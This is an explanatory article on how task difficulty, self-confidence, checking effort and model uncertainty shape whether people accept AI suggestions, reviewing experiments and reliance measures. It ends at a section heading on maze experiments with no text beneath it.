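# How task difficulty and model uncertainty affect whether people accept AI suggestions

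## What accepting an AI suggestion means and how it is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a pathologist might estimate how much of a tissue sample is tumour with a model's estimate beside the image, or a student might ask a chatbot which of five options is right. The person can accept the suggestion, reject it or, if the answer is a number, move part of the way towards it. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on what influences this choice. Two factors that come up repeatedly are the difficulty of the task and the uncertainty of the model. Their effects are hard to separate because the cases people find hard are often the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

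Accepting an AI suggestion means acting on it, whatever one feels about the system. This behaviour is called reliance. Trust is an attitude, and a poor measure of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, points out that people may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, and may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Questionnaires about trust therefore cannot establish how much people rely on advice, so researchers have to observe what people do with it.

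### First answer, advice, final answer

Most of the experiments use the judge-advisor system, a design that psychologists first developed to study advice between people. The participant is the judge, and the advisor can be another person, a crowd or a machine. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran a typical version in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. Participants look at a photograph of a crowd, estimate how many people are in it and rate their confidence. They then see a number offered as advice, labelled as coming either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. With their first answer still in view, they enter a second estimate and confidence rating. In two of the three experiments, the advice was always the true count, so only the label differed between the groups.

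Some versions also give participants feedback. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people judged the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display and saw the true proportion after each final answer. Participants could learn over many trials how good the machine and they themselves were at the task.

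Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's suggestion gives the researcher a baseline, but it also prompts them to think about the question first. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, required a first answer partly because paid online participants who see the advice immediately have little reason to think about the question, which can inflate reliance on wrong advice. Many people at work see the suggestion and the case at the same time, so two-stage experiments may well understate how much they rely on it.

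For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight on advice (most papers write "weight of advice"):

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose someone first guesses 200, receives the advice 300 and settles on 260. The advice was 100 above the first guess and the person moved 60 toward it, so the weight is 60/100, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first guess, and a weight of 1 means they fully adopted the advice. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice and greater than 1 if they went past it.

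As a rough guide, a plain average of the two estimates (a weight of 0.5) usually beats either one alone if the adviser is well-intentioned, the estimates are independent, and judge and adviser are about equally accurate. With a much better adviser, the weight should be higher. People mostly give advice less weight than 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights between 0.32 and 0.48, depending on how good the description of the adviser made the advice sound.

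An average weight can also hide how individuals use advice. As Love and colleagues explain, someone who keeps their first answer on 70% of trials and fully adopts the advice on the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3, the same as someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice. Earlier work on human advisers found peaks in the distribution of weights at 0, 0.5 and 1. A higher average on hard tasks could therefore mean that everyone shifts a little further or that more people give up their own answer altogether, which are psychologically different responses.

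### When advice and first estimate nearly agree

The formula fails if the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Nobody can tell whether the person kept the first answer or followed the advice. Exact matches are rare. They made up 2.33% of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking among patients with schizophrenia, and 0.67% in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* The researchers excluded them in both studies.

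Near matches between the first estimate and the advice cause more trouble, because a small change can produce a large weight. Someone who first says 298, hears 300 and ends on 304 has a weight of 3. In a study by Bo and colleagues, where participants guessed the number of beans in a jar, a first estimate of 600, advice of 544 and a final estimate of 4,480 gave a weight of −69.3. One such value can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. The measure also doesn't capture how agreement affects confidence. Advice of 300 may make someone who guessed 298 much surer without changing their estimate, which is one reason some studies, such as *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), also record the change in confidence.

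Researchers patch the problem in different ways:

- Bogert and colleagues dropped exact matches and excluded extreme weights, with cut-offs at 2 and −1.
- Bo and colleagues treated a first estimate within about 10% of the advice as "perceived agreement" and left it out of their analysis of reliance.
- *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fits one weight to all rounds together, which amounts to an average in which each round counts in proportion to the squared distance between advice and first estimate. A gap of 20 then counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 2.
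- Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, divided the size of the person's movement by that same movement plus the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it loses direction: with a first estimate of 200 and advice of 300, final answers of 275 and 350 both score 0.75.

These choices bear on difficulty in particular. On an easy photograph most first estimates already lie close to the true count, so if the advice is accurate, the awkward near matches will come mostly from easy tasks. A comparison of easy with hard then depends partly on how the researchers handled them. (The formula that Bogert and colleagues print has a further oddity. It takes absolute values, which would score a step away from the advice as a step towards it, yet their lower cut-off of −1 makes sense only for the signed version.)

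### Acceptance and switching

In many tasks, people choose between distinct answers rather than points on a scale, such as when they judge whether a review is genuine or fake or pick one of five options. The simplest measure for these tasks is the acceptance rate, which is the share of all decisions in which people adopt the AI's suggestion as their final answer. Papers often call it the agreement fraction. Switching is a narrower measure that includes only decisions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and it is the share of those in which the person changed to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both.

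Counting every accepted suggestion overstates the AI's influence, because it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. The same problem arises in numerical tasks, where a final estimate can be close to the model's either because the person moved toward it or because they started there (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only for cases of disagreement, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer given that it differs from their own.

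With difficulty in play, the two measures can even move in opposite directions. Take 100 easy cases on which a person agrees with the AI from the start in 90, and switches in 2 of the remaining 10. Acceptance is 92% and switching 20%. Now take 100 hard cases, with agreement from the start in only 50 and a switch in 25 of the other 50. Acceptance has fallen to 75% while switching has risen to 50%. Anyone who looked only at acceptance would conclude that difficulty makes people resist the AI. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general: hard tasks produce more disagreement to begin with.)

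Experiments that show the advice straight away record no first answer, so they cannot observe people switching to the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine human and AI judgements, instead estimates the switching rate using a control group that works without AI. For each case, it takes the share of the control group who disagree with the AI and calculates the fraction by which advice reduces that share. If 40% disagree without advice and 30% with it, the estimated rate is 10/40, or 25%. This group-level estimate cannot identify which individuals changed their minds.

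All of these measures are hard to apply to chatbots. A long answer may be partly right, the user may accept its reasoning but reject its conclusion, and influence can build up over many exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore doubt that a single accept-or-reject figure captures reliance on chatbots. The experiments mostly avoid this problem by giving the chatbot one question with one right answer.

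### Overreliance and underreliance

Neither acceptance nor switching shows whether people were right to follow the AI. Overreliance means accepting a suggestion that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting a suggestion that is right when one's own answer is wrong. For questions with one right answer, the possibilities depend on who was right at the start:

| | AI's suggestion is right | AI's suggestion is wrong |
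|---|---|---|
| **Person's first answer is right** | They agree, and there is no switch to make | Switching is overreliance; staying is correct |
| **Person's first answer is wrong** | Staying is underreliance; switching is correct | Accepting is overreliance, though it makes the answer no worse |

Researchers disagree about how to score the bottom right cell. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) counts it as overreliance, while one of the common scoring schemes that Raees and Papangelis describe leaves it out because the person's first answer was already wrong. Bo and colleagues scored it differently depending on the task. On multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test, they counted swapping one wrong option for another as overreliance, but in the bean-counting task they counted moving to a less wrong number as good use of the advice.

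Studies also use denominators different enough that their headline figures can't be compared. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, and divides the number of switches to a wrong AI answer by the number of those cases in which the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues report that pathologists gave up a correct assessment for the AI's incorrect one in about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. The figure would be higher if it counted only the estimates where this error was possible.

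Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. If a suggestion has a 90% chance of being right and one's own answer a 60% chance, following the suggestion is the better bet, even in the one case out of ten where it fails. The usual definition still counts that case as overreliance. It can also give contradictory diagnoses. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to have relied on it too little, yet researchers find that most of the lost performance comes from accepting wrong suggestions. Guo and colleagues instead compare how often people follow the AI with how often an ideally rational person would do so given the same information, and separately measure the loss from following it in the wrong cases. This is a better account of justified reliance, but it requires knowing the probabilities for each case, which experimenters can estimate and a working doctor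 usually cannot, so the simpler definitions remain in use.

### Two meanings of "difficult"

Objective difficulty is how often people get a task wrong, or how complex it is by some fixed measure. Perceived difficulty is how hard the task feels to the person doing it. Experimenters control objective difficulty directly. Bogert and colleagues used pictures of crowds ranging from 15 to 5,000 people, and made each easy picture by enlarging one quadrant of a hard one, so that both showed the same scene. Others make a maze larger, add noise to an image or increase the number of constraints a solution has to meet.

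Researchers have to ask about perceived difficulty or infer it. Some have participants rate how hard the task was. More often, they use self-confidence, meaning how likely people think it is that their answer is right. Bogert and colleagues, for example, asked participants how confident they were of being within 10% of the true number of people in a crowd, and confirmed that they were less accurate, less confident and slower with large crowds. This approach is reasonable, but a study that measures perceived difficulty by self-confidence cannot test whether low self-confidence is why difficulty matters.

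A task can also be hard for people and easy for a model, or the reverse. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model confidence on ten images from a public dataset. On some of them, the model had low confidence while people had medium to high confidence. Ten images are too few to establish how common this is, but they are enough to show that researchers must measure human difficulty and model uncertainty separately.

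### Where a model's confidence comes from

Model confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, so low confidence means high uncertainty. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, computes a score for each category and converts the scores into class probabilities that add up to 1. Its confidence is the probability of the category it chooses. If "cat" gets 0.8 and "dog" gets 0.2, the model answers "cat" with 80% confidence.

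Language models write text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each one. But a model can often word the same answer in many ways, and the probability is divided among them. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that a low probability may therefore reflect only a choice between wordings. One solution is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, group the answers by meaning, and measure how often they agree. If 17 of 20 answers mean the same thing, the model's confidence can be taken as 85%. Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The two kinds of measure, token probabilities and stated confidence, can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a method that lets the model begin its stated figure with "0."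 and then averages over the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow.

To be useful, a model's stated confidence should first be calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's actual accuracy. When a calibrated model reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A model that is right only 60% of the time at that confidence level is overconfident. Calibration is a property of many answers together, and a calibrated model's confidence can still be useless. For example, a model that is right on 70% of cases and reports 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

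How well a confidence score is calibrated depends heavily on how it is produced. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 685,000 answers to science questions from up to 20 language models, and only agreement among repeated answers was well calibrated. For models that developers have tuned on human feedback, stated percentages can still be better calibrated than raw token probabilities, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), although prompting alone does not reliably correct overconfidence. Even with a good score, the user still needs a threshold for accepting or rejecting an answer, a problem that *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) sets out to address.

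A single confidence figure also combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the outcome: a fair coin lands heads half the time, and no amount of study improves the forecast. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in the model's knowledge, which more or better training data could close. For example, the tumour-cell detector that Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists had learned from one collection of breast cancer images. The study used images from three collections, and the detector made substantial errors on about half the images, which the researchers attribute to differences between the datasets. A pathologist who has seen such tissue before may do better than the model there, but experience doesn't help when the uncertainty is due to chance. So people can't tell from "60% sure" alone whether they have a good reason to trust their own judgement or no reason at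 all.

### Hidden and shown uncertainty

A system can have all of these numbers without showing them to the user. Hidden uncertainty is model uncertainty that the user is not told about, and shown uncertainty is model uncertainty that the interface displays. Bo and colleagues studied both in one experiment, in which they recorded the probability of every token in a chatbot's advice. The model's uncertainty was the same for two groups, but only one group was shown it. That group saw the less probable words in pink and the least probable in red, with an explanation that the colours marked uncertainty, while the other group read the advice as plain text.

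When users can't see a model's uncertainty, their acceptance can still rise or fall with it, but only because the uncertainty is correlated with something they do see, such as a blurred image or an unfamiliar question. Researchers usually study this by grouping cases by the model's confidence and comparing acceptance between the groups, which doesn't show what caused any difference. Displaying the uncertainty can itself change acceptance, and researchers can test this effect by randomly assigning people to see it or not. People may therefore accept suggestions more often when the model is unsure than when it is confident, yet accept those same suggestions less often if the uncertainty is displayed.

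Ibrahim and colleagues report that people tend to read plain, unhedged statements as confident. A chatbot's answer with a 55% chance of being right can therefore seem certain to the user when that figure is hidden.

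## The view that people accept advice because they doubt themselves

The usual explanation is that people take more advice on hard tasks because they doubt their own answers. Someone who counts twelve people in a photograph can check by counting again and doesn't need a second opinion. But someone who guesses that a packed square holds 3,000 people knows the guess could be off by a thousand or more, so they have more reason to use a suggested number. On this view, people can take more advice on a hard task even if the advice looks no better to them, because their own answer looks worse.

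Up to a point, a sensible person should behave like this. Suppose the person's errors and the adviser's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let $s$ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the person's error and $a$ that of the adviser's. The weight on advice that gives the most accurate final estimate on average is then

$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + a^2}$$

If the person and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, a plain average. If a harder task doubles the person's error but leaves the adviser's unchanged, the best weight rises to 0.8. If it doubles both errors, the best weight stays at 0.5. Doubting one's own answer is therefore a good reason to take more advice only when the task has not become just as hard for the adviser.

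People find this comparison hard to make because they usually know much less about the adviser's reasons than about their own. *Seeking advice*, an article on how people sample other opinions, describes this as an asymmetry of information. On a hard task, a person has fewer reasons for their own judgement, but the adviser's number looks the same as it would on an easy task. Someone who responds only to their own doubt will therefore rely on the advice even if the task is hard for the adviser too.

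This can easily happen with AI advice when the model's uncertainty is hidden. A model may be given cases unlike those it was trained on, such as the images from other collections given to the tumour-cell detector in the pathology study. Computer scientists call this covariate shift, and *You'd Better Stop!* studies how people rely on models under it. If the case also looks strange to the user, the user's error and the model's error both grow, but the user is aware only of their own.

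### The crowd-counting experiments

Bogert and colleagues ran three crowd-counting experiments that are the main test of how task difficulty affects people's use of algorithmic advice. The participants were about 1,500 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses. Each participant estimated the number of people in five easy and five hard photographs, shown in random order, and the most accurate fifth earned a bonus. The advice was a number labeled "algorithm" or "crowd", with no indication of how certain it was.

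In the first experiment, each of the 530 participants saw only one of the two labels, crowd or algorithm. Across both groups, hard photographs raised the weight on advice by 0.150 in the baseline model (95% confidence interval 0.134 to 0.167). A second model allowed the effect of difficulty to differ between the labels. In that model, hard photographs raised the weight on the crowd's advice by 0.132 and the weight on the algorithm's advice by about 0.168, a difference of 0.036. Nearly four-fifths of the increase for the algorithm's advice would therefore have happened with advice from other people.

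These two effects are easy to confuse, especially since the paper's title refers only to the smaller one. The smaller effect recurred in the second experiment, in which 514 people saw each label on five photographs. The algorithm label made no reliable difference on easy photographs, but it added 0.038 on hard ones, and in the third experiment it added 0.037. Each of these results was only narrowly significant by the usual statistical test, and the confidence interval in the first experiment ran from 0.004 to 0.068. So the extra preference for algorithms on hard photographs is probably real, but small.

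Self-doubt can explain the larger effect but explains the smaller one less well, since a person who doubts their own count should welcome help from any source. In the first experiment, the two groups began equally confident, but over the later questions the people whose advice was labeled "algorithm" became more confident in their first guesses than the people whose advice was labeled "crowd", and answered faster. The "algorithm" group gave the advice more weight even though they doubted themselves less. A belief that computers are good at counting would explain this better.

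The first two experiments could show that difficulty makes people more open to advice, but not whether it makes them worse at judging it, because the advice was always the true count. In the third experiment, the advice was double the true count on half of the photographs. Overall, participants gave correct advice about 0.11 more weight than doubled advice, and the difference was another 0.035 larger when the advice was labeled "algorithm".

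On hard photographs, however, this ability seems to have disappeared. Bogert and colleagues report an interaction of −0.146 between the quality of the advice and the difficulty of the photograph. They coded correct advice and hard photographs as 1, so the negative number means that the gap between correct and doubled advice shrank on hard photographs, by more than the whole gap of 0.11. For advice from the algorithm, the sum (0.11 + 0.035 − 0.146) is roughly zero. The researchers conclude only that people are sensitive to difficulty and quality together. But if they used the same coding throughout, people gave a doubled count on a hard photograph about as much weight as a true one.

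That would not be surprising, because 30 is obviously wrong for a photograph of 15 people, but few people can tell by eye whether a crowd numbers 4,000 or 8,000. People want advice on a hard photograph because they don't know the answer, and for the same reason they don't notice when the advice is bad.

### The 2007 study and its failed replication

Research on advice between people had reported the same pattern much earlier. The usual citation is a 2007 paper by psychologists Francesca Gino and Don Moore. The abstract of their working paper, reposted in Resource Connection's *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), describes two studies in which people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones. The pattern held whether people received the advice automatically or had to ask for it.

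Participants had to judge, for example, how much a person weighed from a photograph, and the advice was another participant's estimate. The researchers could call the weights wrong because, according to LeCompte's summary in *How Investors Do (or Don't) Take Advice*, the advisers were generally no better informed than the people they advised, so the best strategy was to average the two estimates whatever the difficulty. In terms of the formula above, a hard task raised both errors, and the weight should have stayed at 0.5. LeCompte reports that Gino and Moore's explanation was that hard tasks undermine people's confidence in themselves and inflate their confidence in others. This is the full self-doubt view, which includes the claim that people weight advice wrongly.

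Bogert and colleagues later cited this study as evidence that people rely more on advice when tasks are harder. They also took their rule for excluding extreme weights from it.

It is now unclear whether the result is true. On the website Many Co-Authors, Gino's co-authors state who collected the data for their joint papers and who has the data now. In an entry dated 25 November 2024, Moore wrote that he believed Gino had collected, entered and analysed the data for the paper. He had never had access to the raw data and did not have the data needed to reproduce the published results. He added that a replication had failed to confirm those results and he was unsure what to think about the paper's claims.

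Moore's statement links to the replication but gives neither its design nor its numbers. A replication can fail because the effect is close to zero or much smaller than in the original, or because the new study was too imprecise to detect it. The statement is a good reason to stop using the 2007 paper as evidence, but it does not show that difficulty has no effect on how people use advice.

Much of the self-doubt view has support without the paper. Bogert and colleagues found that people give more weight to advice on hard tasks, and they had far more participants than the 61 LeCompte mentions for one of the original experiments. They found the same pattern when the advice was labeled as coming from a "crowd", so it does not depend on people's attitudes to machines. *Seeking advice* also cites separate work from 2012 in which people relied more on advice when they reported knowing less.

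The claim that people give advice too much weight has lost its main support. Bogert and colleagues' first two experiments can't replace it, because the adviser was always right, so no amount of weight on the advice could be too much. Their third experiment, in which the adviser gave doubled counts, comes closer, but the adviser was wrong by design and not because the photograph was hard to count from. Gino and Moore's studies were supposed to show what people do when the adviser finds the task as hard as they do, which is the situation of someone with a hard case and a model whose prediction is uncertain.

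### Self-confidence and switching

A more direct test of the self-doubt view is to ask people how sure they are of their first answer and then see who changes it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* with 27 master's students, who solved visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but the interface did not show the AI's confidence in each answer.

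In 206 trials, the student's first answer differed from the AI's. Students switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of these trials when their confidence was lowest and in 35.9% when it was highest. The odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence (95% confidence interval 25% to 55%).

One more point of confidence at the bottom of the scale cuts the odds of switching by 42%, but it lowers the switching rate by only about 10 percentage points. A rate of 81.8% means odds of about 4.5 to 1, and cutting those odds by 42% gives 2.6 to 1, which is a rate of 72%.

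Cohen and colleagues accounted for whether the AI's answer and the student's first answer were right, so the result is not just due to unsure students having worse answers. But the study was small, and the researchers decided on this analysis only after the experiment. The average confidence rating was 3.66, so there were probably few trials at the lowest level, which would make the 81.8% figure less reliable. The design helps a little, because each of the two blocks stopped after four disagreements, so no student could contribute more than eight of the 206 trials.

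A larger study, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024), found much the same relationship, although its main question was whether people rely more on a model when human experts have chosen its features, which are the pieces of information it uses. Participants said they preferred models with expert involvement, but that involvement made no difference to how often they followed the advice.

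The experiment also recorded participants' confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The 216 participants, all from the United Kingdom, judged whether each of 20 patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won each of 20 football matches. They saw the model's answer only when it differed from theirs, and they learned nothing about its accuracy or confidence. Participants switched to the model's answer in 45% of the 2,669 disagreements. Each extra point of confidence lowered the chance of switching by 0.49 percentage points, so participants were about 10 percentage points less likely to change an answer given at 60 than one given at 40.

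The two studies agree surprisingly well. If Cohen and colleagues' five-point scale is stretched to run from 0 to 100, each step covers 25 points. Switching fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points per step in their data, and the slope that Kornowicz and Thommes found implies a fall of about 12 over the same distance. Such a close match must be partly luck, since the tasks and participants were so different, but it makes the smaller study easier to believe.

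### Whether to use the advice, and how far

Both of those tasks forced people to either switch answers or keep their own. When people can also move part of the way toward the advice, doubt could make them more likely to use the advice at all, or it could make those who use it move further. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) proposed a model with two stages. In the first, called activation, a person decides whether to use the advice. In the second, called integration, the person decides how much to change their answer.

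More than 1,100 crowdworkers took part in a series of experiments. The tasks were to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit comment, or a person's income bracket from census data. Participants answered on a slider that ran from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other, so a position near the middle meant low confidence. The advice was a position on the same slider, which let participants see how sure the adviser was, unlike in the experiments described so far.

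Participants saw advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a person, but the advice was the same in both cases and was based on the average answer of about 50 earlier participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues counted a participant as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length after seeing the advice.

The label affected the first stage, whether people changed their answers at all. When dating paintings, people changed 52.3% of their responses after advice labelled as coming from an AI and 46.0% after advice labelled as coming from a human. When spotting sarcasm, they changed 34.0% after the AI's advice and 39.8% after the human's. These differences matched people's beliefs, since most thought an AI would be better at dating paintings and a person better at spotting sarcasm. In the second stage, among people who changed their answers, the researchers found no significant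 difference in how they used advice from the two sources.

Self-confidence, by contrast, was related to both stages. A one-standard-deviation increase in initial confidence was associated with about 44% lower odds of using the advice at all (logistic coefficient −0.584). Participants in the United Kingdom and Asia showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in Asia. In the second stage the coefficient was −0.212, which Vodrahalli and colleagues take to mean that people who are sure of their answer change it less.

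The second-stage result could have another explanation. The researchers measured the change in a person's certainty about their original answer, counting increases as positive. Someone who starts at 95% can become only slightly surer when the advice agrees, but much less sure when it doesn't. The limits of the slider alone could produce a negative coefficient. The first stage has a milder version of this problem, which the researchers point out. People who start very close to one end can't register as activated by advice that agrees with them. The evidence that doubt affects whether people use advice is therefore better than the evidence that it affects how much their certainty changes.

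Difficulty could raise the average weight through the first stage alone. Suppose everyone who uses advice moves 60% of the way towards it. If 40% of people use it on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, the average weight rises from 0.24 to 0.36. Bogert and colleagues' published averages can't settle whether their increase of 0.150 came about like this. (They also excluded 14 people from the first experiment who had either followed the advice completely every time or ignored it every time. Difficulty made no difference to those people, but there were too few of them to change the average much.)

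Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested 37 dermatologists, who looked at photographs of skin lesions and decided whether to order a biopsy. Confidence had almost the same relationship with both stages as it had among the crowdworkers. The label made no difference this time, with about 30% of responses changing under either one. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to use the advice, even after controlling for their stated confidence, but experience had no clear effect on how far they moved their answers. A sample of 37 doctors gives a first indication at best, but the results suggest that the link between confidence and the use of advice is not limited to people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments.

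### Feeling unsure and being wrong

If people take advice because they doubt themselves, the difficulty they perceive should matter more than objective difficulty. A task that people usually get wrong without realising it should not make them more open to advice.

Cohen and colleagues' puzzles come close to this case. The students' first answers were right only 37% of the time, yet their average confidence was well above the middle of the scale, so they had good reason to doubt themselves more than they did. When they disagreed with the AI and it was right, they ended up with its answer only about 65% of the time. Otherwise, they kept their wrong answer or switched to another wrong one.

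Kornowicz and Thommes' two tasks offer a sharper contrast, because objective difficulty and reliance went in opposite directions:

| Kornowicz and Thommes | Medical cases | Football matches |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 63.4% | 46.4% |
| Model right when the two disagreed | 53.0% | 69.4% |
| Participants switched to the model's answer | 53.9% | 37.8% |

The football task was much harder than the medical one. Participants did worse than chance on it, and when they disagreed with the model, it was right more than twice as often as they were. Yet they switched to the model's answer less often than on the medical cases, where doing so helped them little.

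People were 18 percentage points more likely to switch on medical cases than on football, even when the analysis held their stated confidence constant. Football may have felt more familiar than cardiology to the British participants, whom the researchers recruited partly because they would understand football. But if that explains the gap, the sense that medicine is a matter for experts didn't show up in the confidence ratings. Alternatively, people may have thought an AI model was better suited to diagnosis than to football. The comparison is good evidence that objective difficulty alone does not determine reliance, but weaker evidence that perceived difficulty does, because the researchers didn't ask participants how hard each task felt.

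Weaker chess players are another example of people who doubt themselves too little. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament players to evaluate positions from past games and let them revise their evaluations after seeing the answers of a stronger or a weaker player. Good advice could have narrowed the gap between strong and weak players, but it didn't, partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their own evaluations. They didn't necessarily reject advice more often, since a weak player is likely to lose more each time they reject a good adviser's answer. But whatever doubt they felt was not enough to make up for their lower ability.

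### Whether doubt is the cause

Across the studies that measured confidence, people who were less sure of an answer were consistently more likely to give it up. This doesn't show that doubt was the reason, because none of these studies assigned people to be confident or unsure. Something else could cause both the low confidence and the switching.

An ambiguous case could make people both doubt themselves and accept advice, without the doubt causing the acceptance. A painting that might be Baroque or Romantic makes people unsure, and it also makes the other answer look plausible once someone suggests it. A person might then switch because they looked again and found the suggestion convincing. Cohen and colleagues controlled for whether each answer was right, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since some wrong answers are much more plausible than others.

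Differences between people could also explain the pattern, since self-assured people may give high confidence ratings and dislike taking advice without one causing the other. Comparing each person's sure answers with their unsure ones would remove this problem, but the published slopes mix comparisons within and between people. People may also accept a suggested route through a large maze because checking it is tedious, however sure they feel.

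If difficulty affected people only by making them doubt themselves, its effect should disappear once confidence is held constant. Bogert and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this. In their first experiment, adding the full set of controls, which included initial confidence, reduced the effect of difficulty from 0.132 to 0.081, about three-fifths of its original size.

Difficulty may also influence people in a way unrelated to doubt, or the measure of confidence may have been too crude. Participants had only four options, from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", and two people who both choose "somewhat confident" may differ a lot. Some of the remaining effect of difficulty could therefore still be doubt that the question didn't capture. The researchers also added other controls at the same time, so the whole drop in the effect can't be attributed to confidence. The test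 is consistent with self-doubt being part of the explanation, but it doesn't support the idea that self-doubt is the whole explanation.

An older set of experiments on human advice changed people's circumstances instead of just measuring their confidence. Yaniv (2012) compared participants who had a full view of the problem with "blindfolded" ones, who had to work from other people's opinions without first forming their own. The blindfolded participants had an advantage, yet they were less confident in their estimates in all three studies. The experimental manipulation thus produced both low confidence and good use of advice. But the blindfolded participants also had no opinion of their own to defend, which may have helped them more than any doubt.

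To isolate the effect of doubt, an experimenter would have to change people's confidence without changing the task or the advice. One way would be to tell a random half of the participants that they had done badly in a practice round. If they then switched to the suggested answer more often than the others on the same questions, doubt would be the cause. Doubt could not be the only influence on reliance, though, because other experiments have found that harder tasks don't change people's preference for algorithms, or even reduce their reliance on them.

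## The view that people accept advice because checking it takes effort

People may also accept more advice on hard tasks because solving the task or checking the advice takes effort. On this view, people weigh that effort against what they gain by being right. Harder tasks take more effort, so people check less and accept more, even if their opinion of their own ability and the AI's stays the same.

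*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates how overreliance spreads through a population. Its simulated users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer without checking it, or use the answer and check it. Accepting the answer unchecked takes the least effort. Checking it can take a lot, because users who find a mistake then have to correct it.

### When checking is worth it

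Checking a suggestion pays off only if the suggestion is wrong and the check reveals the error. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $r$ the chance that a check finds and corrects the mistake, $V$ the extra value of a right answer over a wrong one, and $c$ the cost of checking. Someone who weighs these up will accept the suggestion unchecked if

$$c > q \times r \times V$$

In an invented example, a worker earns £2 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and values their time at 10p a minute. The AI is wrong in one case in five, and checking always corrects the mistake. Checking is therefore worth 0.2 × £2 = 40p, or four minutes of work. The worker will check an easy case, which takes two minutes, but accept the AI's answer on a hard case, which would take six. If the pay doubles to £4, checking is worth 80p, or eight minutes, so the worker will check the hard case too.

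These numbers apply if the AI is wrong equally often on easy and hard cases. If it is instead wrong on two in five hard cases, checking a hard case is worth 80p even at the original pay, and the worker should spend the six minutes. But the worker has to know that the error rate has doubled. If the model's uncertainty is hidden, they will probably keep assuming that it is wrong one time in five and accept its suggestion.

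Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out the related choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the task alone. Suppose a right answer earns a reward $R$, a wrong one costs a penalty $L$, and solving the task takes effort worth $e$. If the AI is right with probability $p_{AI}$ and the person with probability $p_{self}$, accepting has the higher expected value when

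$$p_{AI} \geq p_{self} - \frac{e}{R + L}$$

If the effort is worth a tenth of what is at stake, the last term is 0.1, so a person who would be right 80% of the time should accept advice that is right only 75% of the time. Holstein and colleagues point out that even a perfectly rational person who knows all the probabilities would do this. Whether accepting the advice is a mistake depends on who bears the consequences of errors. A worker who loses a few pence by being wrong can reasonably skip a check that a patient or an employer would have wanted.

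A harder task can change this comparison by lowering $p_{self}$, as the self-doubt view describes, or by raising $e$. If $e$ were zero, the stakes would not affect the inequality, and people would choose whichever answer was more likely to be right. So if higher stakes make people accept fewer suggestions, effort must be part of the explanation.

### The maze experiments

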